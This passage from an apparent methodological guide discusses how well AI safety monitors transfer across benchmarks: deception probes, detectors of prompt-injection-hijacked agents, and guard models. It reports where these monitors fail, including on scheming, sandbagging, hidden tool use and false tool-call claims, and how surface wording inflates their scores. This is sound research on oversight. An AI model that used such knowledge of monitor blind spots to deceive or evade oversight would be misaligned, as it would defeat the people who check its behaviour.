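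Two benchmarks can use the same label for different things. Kumar counted an answer as deceptive if the model had instructions to lie, but 29 to 41 percent of those answers were correct. The probe distinguished both the correct answers and the real lies from honest answers with AUROCs of at least 0.998. It may therefore detect the instruction to lie more than the lie itself. On a benchmark that counts only false statements as lies, the probe's high scores on those correct answers would be false alarms.

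*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) looked for answers that contradicted a belief the model had stated without pressure. About a quarter of the paper's labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information. A change in labelling procedure alone can therefore lower a detector's score.

The third premise matters most when the transferred detector scores poorly. Researchers can test it with a within-target control, training the same kind of detector on part of the new benchmark and testing it on the rest. If the control scores 0.95 and the transferred detector scores 0.50, the new data contain a usable signal that the transferred detector missed. If both score about 0.50, the features may be too weak or the labels too noisy, so the result is poor evidence about transfer.

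### Hijacked agents on two benchmarks

Attackers can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in an email, web page or other text that its tools return. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after it has finished. They trained the detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic records, and tested them on AgentDojo, which has recorded runs of real models. The main AgentDojo test used 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign runs. As a control, they also trained the same detectors on AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks held out from training.

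The table gives AUROCs. The last row is AlignmentCheck, a released prompt that asks a language model whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set. It needs no training and runs here on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the detector reads | Within AgentDrift | AgentDrift to AgentDojo | Within AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioral features, such as number of calls and length of tool outputs | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
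| Behavioral features and a count of each tool | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behavioral features and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| A numerical summary of each step's text | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies in the full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| The user's request and the agent's actions (AlignmentCheck) | 0.856 | 0.930 | not trained |

None of the five trained detectors beat chance on AgentDojo, and every 95 percent interval included 0.5. The controls show that this is a real failure of transfer for the two text detectors, but the evidence is less clear for the other three. Abbasi and colleagues required a control score of at least 0.80 before calling a benchmark learnable. The behavioral detector scored well below that threshold, so its features may be weak on AgentDojo, and the detector that adds tool counts missed the threshold by 0.003. The sequence detector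 passed, but when the researchers held out attackers' goals instead of users' tasks, the control scores for all three dropped to between 0.645 and 0.719.

A high control score also doesn't show that a detector has learned how a hijacked agent behaves, because AgentDojo and AgentDrift are both easy to learn from their wording. Five fixed phrases used in AgentDojo's planted instructions appear in 99.6 percent of its hijacked runs and in no benign run, so searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74 percent of benign training records but only 5 percent of attacked ones.

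AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930 on Llama and 0.934 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It trailed the detector with tool counts by 0.023 on AgentDrift but led it by 0.457 on AgentDojo, so which detector ranks higher depends on the benchmark. AlignmentCheck's result may be somewhat optimistic, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind.

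The result also depended on which runs counted as negatives. The main test left out 4,987 runs in which an attack failed. Counting them as negatives raised the trained detectors' AUROCs to between 0.572 and 0.645, because these detectors scored failed attacks below benign runs. A study that used this definition would have reported weak transfer instead of none.

Abbasi and colleagues tested transfer between one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. The two benchmarks differ in tools, attacks, labels and the origin of the records, so the study cannot show which difference caused the failure.

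### Why unfamiliar tools reverse the order

Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues used only AgentDrift and hid a random share of its tool names at test time. Tool coverage is the share of test calls whose tool appeared in training.

As coverage fell from 100 percent to 78, 48, 23 and 0 percent, the AUROC of the detector with tool counts fell from 0.879 to 0.853, 0.825, 0.800 and 0.787. The purely behavioral detector, which ignores tool names, stayed at 0.830 and overtook it near 50 percent coverage. The sequence detector fell from 0.936, the highest of the three, to 0.674, the lowest.

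These reversals come mainly from inputs that were absent from training. The detector with tool counts scores each record by adding a weighted sum of the counts to a weighted sum of behavioral features. When it recognizes no tools, all the counts are zero, which never happened in training, and the tool part adds the same constant to every score. This doesn't change the order of the records, so the ranking depends only on the behavioral weights. Those weights were fitted for use with the tool counts, and on their own they rank records worse than the weights of a detector that uses only behavioral features.

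The constant does affect the threshold. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain, such as email or banking, with all its tools, the constant multiplied every record's odds of being an attack by about 5 to 7. The false-positive rate rose from 0.12–0.32 to 0.50–0.72.

The sequence detector represents each tool by a list of learned numbers and uses one shared list for all unknown tools. No training record contained an unknown tool, so training never fitted the shared list to any examples.

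Input dropout largely fixes the problem. The researchers replaced each tool name with the "unknown" marker 20 percent of the time during training, so the sequence detector learned from examples with unknown tools. Its AUROC at zero coverage rose from 0.674 to 0.794, with no loss at full coverage, and its ranking against the detector with tool counts no longer reversed in any held-out domain. For the detector with tool counts, they added a copy of the training set with every count set to zero, which turned its reversal against the behavioral detector into a near tie.

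The mechanism is convincing, but the 50 percent crossing point is probably specific to AgentDrift. A similar test within AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the behavioral detector and the one with tool counts. Holding out user tasks in AgentDrift would have given no warning, because the held-out tasks used the same tools and the scores hardly changed.

Thresholds also failed even when there were no untrained inputs. The detector that summarizes each step's text kept an AUROC of at least 0.904 in every held-out domain. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.001 in the standard test to 0.106 in one domain, and it caught only 34.5 percent of attacks in another.

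### A good AUROC when attacks are rare

The detector with tool counts had an AUROC of 0.879 within AgentDrift. At a threshold set on training data, it caught 77.1 percent of attacks and flagged 19.2 percent of negatives. If 2 percent of sessions are attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one. Precision also varied with the kind of negative, from 0.117 with only ordinary benign records to 0.039 with only hard negatives, which are harmless records that are difficult to tell from attacks.

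AlignmentCheck ranked AgentDojo runs far better, but with Llama its released decision rule still flagged 17.3 percent of benign runs. At a 2 percent attack rate, its precision on AgentDojo would be 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude. On AgentDrift, its precision with Claude would be only 0.054, so even an untrained monitor's error rates can change a great deal between benchmarks.

Published evaluations rarely reveal such problems. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. Six of the eleven had neither a second benchmark nor a within-target control.

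### The transfer matrix for deception probes

Researchers often study transfer between kinds of lie by training a probe on each dataset and testing it on all of them. Here are Kumar's AUROCs for the version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on factual lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual lies | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
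| Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 |

The diagonal cells are controls in which a probe is trained and tested on the same dataset, and they show that all three datasets can be learned. Transfer can also work in only one direction. The role-play probe does well on factual lies, but the factual probe is near chance on role-play.

An AUROC well below 0.5, such as 0.215, means the detector's scores are inverted. Reversing them would give 0.785, but a researcher needs labels from the new dataset to know to do that. Without those labels, an inverted detector is worse than random guessing, because it flags mostly honest answers.

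Kumar concludes that types of deception grow more distinct as models get larger. On contradicted beliefs, the role-play probe's AUROCs support this (0.797, 0.854, 0.433 and 0.222 from the smallest of four models to the largest), but the factual probe's do not (0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147). Four models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but these results show that a transfer score measured on one monitored model can be badly wrong for another.

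Other studies found a similar drop on new kinds of lie. On Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues' probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five, with 6 of the 30 cross-dataset results below 0.5. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as lie detectors, which scored 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training and 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned.

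### Liars' Bench and its uneven coverage

Liars' Bench, the source of five of the six datasets in Al Zami and colleagues' matrix, has 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models and seven datasets, but not every model has data for every dataset. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on lies the models were instructed to tell and tested them on three other kinds of lies. They had all three kinds for Llama, two each for Mistral and Qwen, and one for Gemma.

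AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used for training and 0.67 on other kinds, but the second average covers a different mix of lies for each model. For Gemma, the only other kind available was false claims about the model itself. On Llama, that kind was the easiest to transfer to: AUROC fell by 0.18, compared with 0.49 for wrong answers given in a harmful context. A higher transfer score on Gemma than on Qwen could therefore be due to the kinds of lie tested rather than the models.

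More training data did not solve the transfer problem. Beyond about 560 training examples, the probes kept improving on the kind of lie they were trained on, but their average AUROC on the other kinds fell slightly.

The best-known inversion on Liars' Bench occurs when a model falsely denies knowing something hazardous. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 for nearly all their transferred probes on this dataset. They conclude that the model represents fabrications and false denials in opposite ways.

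Al Zami and colleagues' data suggest a simpler explanation, which is that both the low and high probe scores come largely from the wording of the answers. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations, and a probe that happened to give denials low scores would get about 0.08. Their probe scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Among answers with exactly the same wording, the layer-40 probe scored 0.779, only slightly above the 0.733 that the highest-scoring random directions reached.

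Moustafa and colleagues also illustrate how to match a control to a detector. On Mistral, their six transferred probes averaged 0.41 to 0.48, and a control probe trained on the target datasets averaged 0.93. The control uses the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" Only one transferred probe, which averaged 0.41, uses the same activations, so the comparison is fair for that probe.

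For wrong answers in a harmful context, the same control reached only 0.61 on Gemma 2 27B, so low transfer scores there are weak evidence of failed transfer. Liars' Bench has no answers written by Gemma 2, so the model must have been given another model's lies, which may have weakened the control.

### Finding the part of a probe that transfers

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Within-target controls scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively, so all three datasets were learnable.

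They then looked for a part of the activations that would transfer better. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 components most improved the score on the target dataset. They still fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. With 8 to 15 components on average, the scores on the two harder datasets rose by 0.22 and 0.23, close to the controls.

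Yoo and Skapars call this an upper bound because they used target labels to choose the components. They scored each probe on items held out from that choice, so the gain is not just selection noise. The gain shows that a transferable signal exists, but anyone with enough labels to find it this way could train a probe on the target directly.

A second method used no target labels. A language model read examples for each component and judged whether the component reflected a general feature of deception. Keeping the 19 top-rated components raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. This result is much better evidence of transfer, although it comes from one monitored model and one training dataset.

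*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have both general and domain-specific directions for truth, which would explain why some probes transfer and others fail. It also reports that the similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicts transfer almost perfectly (*R*² of at least 0.95). Al Zami and colleagues tried a similar measure on their role-play directions and got 0.67. Calculating the measure requires a probe trained on the target's labels, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for forecasting it.

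### Held-out failures in MOOD

Researchers who test an existing safety classifier on a supposedly new failure often can't know whether its training data included similar cases. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests these models on seven kinds of failure that the training data exclude.

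The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations that a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught. The last column adds two detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is compared with the training data. Feng and colleagues set every threshold to flag 1 percent of familiar safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard model | With novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 |
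| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tool calls | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 89.7 |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8 and 45.7 percent, but these include the familiar conversations. The averages over the seven held-out failures alone are 31.3 and 39.2 percent. The novelty detectors helped most where the guard model already caught a fair number of failures, and barely helped with the three kinds it missed.

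The meaning of "unsafe" also varies across these tests. The guard model learned the label from harmful replies in ordinary conversations, and Feng and colleagues describe insecure code as qualitatively different from the failures in the training data. A score of zero on insecure code may reflect a narrow training label as much as a weak detector.

Feng and colleagues tuned the weight of the novelty detectors without using any of the seven failures, which is good practice, but the threshold still failed on harmless, unfamiliar data. On safe conversations translated into Swahili, the guard model alone had no false alarms, but adding both novelty detectors increased the false alarm rate to 97.8 percent. With only the detector based on internal activations, the rate was 98.4 percent, and adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced it to 7.6 percent.

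### Predicting the gap on a new board

A lead on several boards still leaves open what will happen on the next one. In an invented example, detector A leads detector B by 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 AUROC on three boards. The mean gap is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.03. With three results, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average gap extends 4.30 standard errors on either side:

0.04 ± 4.30 × 0.03/√3 = −0.035 to 0.115

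Someone about to use the detectors on one new board needs a prediction interval. For *B* boards with mean gap *m* and standard deviation *s*, it is

*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*B*)

where *t* is the same multiplier as in the confidence interval. The 1 under the square root stands for the new board's own variation, and 1/*B* stands for the uncertainty in the average. The interval here is

0.04 ± 4.30 × 0.03 × √(4/3) = −0.109 to 0.189

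A won on all three boards, but the results are compatible with B winning easily on a fourth. If ten boards had given the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would be 0.019 to 0.061, which would establish that A is better on average. The prediction interval for a new board would still be −0.031 to 0.111. If the true mean and standard deviation were exactly 0.04 and 0.03, B would win on about 9 percent of new boards, and testing more boards would not change that.

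With one new board, neither interval can be calculated, because a single gap contains no information about how much gaps vary.

Al Zami and colleagues found a real example. They tested the ordinary probe and a persona direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive roles and when it plays honest ones.

| Test | Persona direction | Ordinary probe | Gap |
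|---|---|---|---|
| Five Liars' Bench datasets | 0.899 | 0.778 | +0.121 |
| Lies collected by the UK AI Security Institute | 0.977 | 0.971 | +0.006 |
| Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition | 0.705 | 0.784 | −0.079 |

The mean gap across the three results is 0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.100. The prediction interval for a fourth result runs from −0.48 to 0.51, so these three are almost useless for predicting it. The largest lead is the least reliable, because the researchers designed some of the roles after seeing detectors fail on Liars' Bench.

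The formula also applies to tasks within a benchmark. On MOOD's seven failures, the novelty detectors added 7.9 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0. The prediction interval for an eighth kind of failure is −16 to 31 points. This interval is rough because the gains cluster near zero or well above it and don't follow a bell curve.

Rankings vary even when the benchmark stays the same. In the split-half test by Natarajan and colleagues, the probe rankings on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.69. Seeds also matter more on unfamiliar data, so the gap between methods on each benchmark should be an average over several runs with different seeds.

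### Boards that share a source

A prediction interval assumes that the boards are independent draws. Suppose a researcher splits each of the three invented boards into two near-identical halves and counts them as six boards, with gaps of 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.07. The confidence interval for A's average lead shrinks from (−0.035, 0.115) to (0.012, 0.068), so the lead becomes statistically significant without any new evidence.

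Real benchmarks can overlap in less obvious ways. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored a perfect 1.000 on each of the other two. All three datasets used the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template instead of deception. Although the result is good evidence that the probe works across subjects, it is weak evidence that the probe would work on lies in another format.

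Kumar's probes improved greatly after training on several writing styles, such as pirate talk and formal prose. They averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on four styles left out of training. This shows transfer to new styles, but it doesn't show transfer to lies that models tell without being instructed to.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how detectors of malicious prompts perform with and without shared sources, using 18 datasets. When training and test items came from the same datasets, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Holding out one whole dataset at a time reduced it to 0.912, and across four models the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 points. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6 percent of the time.

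Before these tests, Fomin merged two of the datasets because both came from password-guessing games with identical system prompts. Holding out only one would have left the same prompts in the training data.

Benchmarks can be related even when their developers tried to make them new. Feng and colleagues made sure that MOOD's seven failures differed from the training data, but not that they differed from one another. Training on one of the two tool-use failures improved detection of the other, so the seven results amount to fewer than seven independent tests of transfer.

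A detector can also use the same model that generated a benchmark's records. A Llama 3.3 70B model generated the AgentDrift records, and AlignmentCheck scored 0.856 on them with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.817 with Claude. On AgentDojo, the scores were almost equal, at 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. Llama's score relative to Claude's was therefore 0.043 higher on AgentDrift than on AgentDojo, with a 95 percent interval of 0.019 to 0.067. Abbasi and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the text helped Llama, though the two models also differ in ability.

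## Designing and reporting a small comparison

Most comparisons of detectors will stay small because tasks are hard to build. A small study can still be useful if the researcher decides what it is meant to show before training anything. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new probe, A, is better than an established one, B.

### The claim and the smallest useful gap

What a study has to repeat depends on the claim it makes. "A beats B" can mean four things. A claim about two trained copies needs only enough items, while the others need new runs, tasks or leaderboards. Hardy and colleagues found that the same leaderboards can support one claim and not another. The leaderboards ranked complete systems, each a model with its own scaffold, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but reliability for the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A company buying a finished system could therefore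 trust those rankings much more than a developer choosing a model for different software.

The researcher then chooses the smallest gap that would change a decision. For example, a team might replace its current monitor only if the new one catches at least five more attacks in a hundred at the same false-positive rate. Knopov and Shvai used a margin of 0.01 AUROC to compare two training methods, because the newer one was more complicated and a smaller gain would not have justified adopting it. That is a good reason, but they set the margin during the analysis. Setting it before seeing the results is safer, because a researcher who has seen them can pick a margin that gives the desired answer.

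The number of runs a comparison needs depends largely on the margin. Knopov and Shvai needed 12 runs per method to show equality within a margin of 0.01. They would have needed about five for a margin of 0.02 and 45 for a margin of 0.005. On a small language dataset where training was unstable, a margin of one percentage point of accuracy would have required 636. A researcher who knows this in advance can choose a wider margin or a different question.

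### A pilot to measure variation

A pilot is a small preliminary study that estimates how much results vary. Knopov and Shvai recommend four to six pilot runs per method. Even with five, the main study could need anywhere from half to 3.7 times the number of runs calculated from the pilot.

They tested this procedure on 1,000 copies of one image classifier, each trained with a different seed. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs for each of two identical "methods", calculated how many runs would give an 80 percent chance of showing equality, and then drew that many new runs. The new runs showed equality only 60 to 66 percent of the time, because two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. Replacing the pilot's variance with its upper 80 percent confidence limit, which means multiplying it by 1.74 when each method has five runs, raised the success rate to 78 to 80 percent. At the wider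 of the two margins they tested, it also raised the average number of runs from 34 to 50, including the pilot.

Variation between tasks is harder to estimate. With four pilot tasks, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 3.7 times the observed value, even before accounting for seed noise. Published results for older detectors can help if they include a score for each task. Qiu used earlier systems' results on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much precision a test would lose by taking all 40 of its tasks from two software projects. The prediction was close to the measured loss, and the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. A pair of older detectors used this way should differ from each other about as much as A and B do, because the gap between similar detectors varies less from task to task.

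The simplest way to use a pilot is to leave its runs out of the final comparison. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) shows that researchers can combine pilot results with later ones without bias if they fix the weight of each stage beforehand.

A pilot can also help choose the tasks. *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, by Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, studies fuzzers, which look for software bugs by feeding programs random inputs, and recommends using a pilot to find the programs that best distinguish one fuzzer from another. Choosing tasks this way saves runs, but it would bias a claim about new tasks. Tasks on which two detectors clearly differ are not typical, so the average gap on them will probably be larger than the gap across all tasks.

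### Dividing the budget

When each task has its own training runs, the best number of runs per task is

runs per task = (seed standard deviation / task standard deviation) × √(cost of a task / cost of a run)

Here a "run" means running A and B once each, and the seed standard deviation is the standard deviation of the gap between them across seeds. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for language models that solve programming problems several times.

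To see where the rule comes from, let *S* be the number of runs per task. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average gap is proportional to

(task variance + seed variance / *S*) × (cost of a task + *S* × cost of a run)

Multiplying this out gives one term that grows with *S*, another that shrinks with *S*, and two that do not depend on it. The total is lowest when the growing and shrinking terms are equal, which gives the rule.

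In an invented example, the seed standard deviation is 0.03, the task standard deviation is 0.06, and adding a task uses as much of the budget as 16 runs. The rule gives (0.03/0.06) × √16, or two runs per task. The table shows the designs that fit a budget equivalent to 360 runs.

| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.0146 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0142 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.0146 |
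| 8 | 15 | 0.0157 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0191 |

One to four runs per task work almost equally well, so rough estimates of the costs and standard deviations are good enough. If tasks are free, the rule gives zero runs per task, and the researcher should use one run per task and as many tasks as possible. But with only one run per task, the researcher cannot tell seed noise from real differences between tasks.

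Medical researchers have a similar problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, since patients at one clinic resemble each other. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give formulas for the number of clinics. Adapted to gaps between detectors, the number of tasks for 80 percent power is approximately

tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (task variance + seed variance / *S*) / (smallest useful gap)²

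In the example, with two runs per task, detecting a gap of 0.05 takes 13 tasks, or 15 after correcting for the small sample. Detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 80 tasks, so a researcher who cannot build that many should not plan a study to detect it.

### When the budget rule fails

The rule gives bad advice when a researcher uses the same trained copy on every task, because more tasks then do not average out seed noise. If a seed shifts the gap equally on every task, two trained copies of each method on 20 tasks give a standard error of 0.025, not 0.014. Getting back to 0.014 takes 40 copies of each method, which is the same number of training runs as two for each of 20 tasks. In this design, the formula gives the ratio of trained copies to tasks. (This ignores the cost of scoring every copy on every task, which is usually small for a probe.)

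If a claim concerns only the tasks in the study, task variation is irrelevant. Once those tasks exist, the remaining money should go to runs, or to items if item noise is larger. For a claim about other monitored models, part of the budget has to pay for more models.

Choosing the cheapest tasks can also leave gaps in what a benchmark covers. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) tested cheap-first selection on a benchmark of customer-service agents, and the selected tasks failed its coverage requirement every time. The paper therefore treats a task budget as incomplete without a rule for what the tasks must cover.

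### Fixing the plan in advance

Before the main runs, the researcher should write down the methods and their settings, the tasks, the seeds, the metric, the main comparison, and the rules for excluding runs and for stopping. Publishing a dated copy of such a plan is called preregistration.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom a researcher has without a plan set in advance. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number shifts language models' estimates, as it does with people. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong human-like effect, no effect or the reverse effect. A researcher testing a prompted monitor has similar freedom to choose the prompt, model and sampling settings.

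Some economists argue that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a version that works, and that published papers usually don't show the search. This is convincing, although a researcher could still search first and register only the version that worked. In the template, Vaccaro asks researchers to list their pilot tests, but readers have to trust the list. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) offer a shorter template in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, which may suit trained detectors better.

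A test set that nobody has seen protects more directly against searching for a favorable result. For prompted monitors, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the experiment, then running it on the next model released that meets stated conditions, such as a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) is a good example of a small comparison. It compares small neural networks that search a grid for a ball. The plan fixed the seeds, the main comparisons and the smallest gap that would count as important, which was 15 percentage points. The final test used 64 new maps, which the software would open only after the analysis was fixed. Reveron-Fonseca added one network after looking at partial results and labelled its results exploratory. Two interrupted runs were restarted with the same seeds,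 and their partial outputs were kept.

The same rule works well for exclusions. A researcher can repeat a run that crashed for an unrelated reason, but a run that finished with a terrible score still counts as a result.

### Adding seeds until A leads

Suppose A and B are equally good. A researcher who prefers A trains one copy of each and keeps adding a run of each until A's average is higher. The chance that A leads at some point within *n* runs is

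1 − C(2*n*, *n*) / 4ⁿ

where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*. It is 50 percent for one run, 69 percent for three, 75 percent for five and 82 percent for ten. With no limit, A will eventually lead. Each run is honest, but the researcher stops only when luck favors A.

Collecting data until a comparison reaches statistical significance makes false positives more likely. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated trials with no true effect, testing the data at the usual 5 percent level after every ten people per group, and found a false positive in 19.5 percent of trials within ten tests and 37.6 percent within 100. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) cites a survey in which more than 55 percent of psychologists admitted adding data until the results looked good.

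The safest rule is to fix the number of runs. A researcher who wants to stop early can instead use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated looks at the data. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, designed one for algorithms whose training is random. A comparison of two detectors could work like this:

1. Choose a batch size and a maximum number of batches, such as six batches of five runs per method.
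2. Divide the 5 percent error rate among the six looks, which gives 0.83 percent each.
3. Train the first batch and calculate the gap between the methods' averages.
4. Shuffle the method labels within each batch many times, to see how large a gap chance would produce.
5. Stop if the real gap exceeds the threshold for that look. Otherwise, train another batch and test all the runs together.
6. If the sixth look is not significant, report that the comparison is undecided.

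After the first batch of five runs per method, the ten scores can be split evenly between the two methods in 252 ways. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.79 percent, so the study can stop there only if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting the maximum number of runs per method to at least 30, although the test will stop much earlier when the comparison is easy. If the test reaches the maximum without a decision, it has not shown that the two methods perform equally, though the paper sometimes describes the result that way. The test also covers only a single task. A claim about new tasks would require a different test, in which each batch adds tasks.

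An e-process is a running measure of evidence that lets a researcher stop at any time without planning when to check the results. If there is no true difference, it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. However, it has lower power than an ordinary test. In the simulated trial with a real effect, the e-processes had detected the effect in 17 to 21 percent of studies by 200 people per group, compared with 52 percent for an ordinary test planned at that size.

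### What to report

| Report | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Every run's score | Whether one unusual run explains the gap |
| The number of seeds and what each one changes | Whether the spread includes new data splits or only new starting weights |
| Positives and negatives in each task, and any groups they come from | How much the choice of items could matter |
| The gap on each task | Whether the lead depends on one task |
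| The tuning budget for each method, including discarded versions | Whether more tuning explains the win |
| The interval and what it resamples | Which claim the interval supports |
| Failed, interrupted and excluded runs | Whether the missing runs would change the result |

*Phantom Gains* (2026) shows why individual runs matter. It tested a method in which a language model trains on its own most common answers. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. With the second, it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third, it gained 18 and lost 24. The first seed alone would have made the method look helpful. The paper reports all three results instead of pooling them into one p-value, which seems right.

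*Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) describes its seeds well. It explains that each of its ten seeds sets the training/validation split, the starting weights, the data order and the dropout, and that some GPU operations may still vary. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) reports all ten results for each method that trains randomly, but only one for each deterministic method, because repeating the same fit would create "invented independent replicates".

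A number after a ± sign needs the same care. In some summaries, *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) reports a standard deviation calculated from 21 results that mix datasets and seeds. The paper warns that this figure includes differences between datasets and does not measure variation across three seeds.

### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose a paper says, "A is state of the art and generalises." The table gives statements that three invented studies could support. All intervals are 95 percent intervals.

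| Evidence | Supported statement |
|---|---|
| Two tasks, three seeds | "With one monitored model, A's average AUROC was 0.04 higher than B's on task 1 (interval over training runs 0.017 to 0.063) and 0.01 higher on task 2 (−0.035 to 0.055). We do not know which is better on other tasks." |
| Twelve tasks | "A led B on nine of twelve lie-detection tasks that we chose before seeing results, by 0.03 on average (interval over tasks 0.005 to 0.055). On another task of this kind, we would expect a gap between −0.06 and 0.12." |
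| Five untouched boards | "A led B on all five boards that nobody had used to build or tune either detector, by 0.04 on average (interval over boards 0.015 to 0.065). On another board of this kind, we would expect a gap between −0.02 and 0.10." |

The last figures in the second and third statements are prediction intervals. Both include zero, so even the study with five boards does not show that A will beat B on a new board. None of the studies supports calling A "state of the art", because that would require comparing it with the best existing detectors under equal tuning budgets, and B is only one of them.

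### Do repeated runs cost too much?

For many detectors, repeated runs take little compute. Reveron-Fonseca trained 188 small networks on one laptop processor in about 30 hours, and a linear probe on stored activations usually takes even less compute. The choice of metric can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Detecting a ten-point gap took about ten seeds with the final success rate, but would have taken about a hundred with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the network had learned the task.

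The objection is stronger for detectors that require fine-tuning a large model or training a new network for each item. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an ordinary comparison of five fuzzers, with 20 runs on each of 23 programs, takes 55,200 processor hours. For 11 fuzzers on 20 programs, 20 runs distinguished about 55 percent of the pairs of fuzzers. Zhang and colleagues say they are not asking researchers simply to run more trials.

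Repeating a test can also add little precision. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 language models on 99 programming problems and found that unlimited repeats would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by only 14 percent, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Repeats may likewise add little for a prompted monitor whose verdicts rarely change.

Cost is a good reason to run fewer repeats, but it doesn't justify making the same claim without them. A researcher who can run each method only once can still compare the two trained detectors on many items and state that the result applies only to those detectors.

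### Do large gaps need statistics?

Ruling out seed noise takes little statistical work when the gap between two methods is very large. If A's true lead is 0.10 and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, comparing one run of each method gives the wrong order about once in 5,000 comparisons. Reporting the individual scores from three runs of each method would convince most readers without a statistical test.

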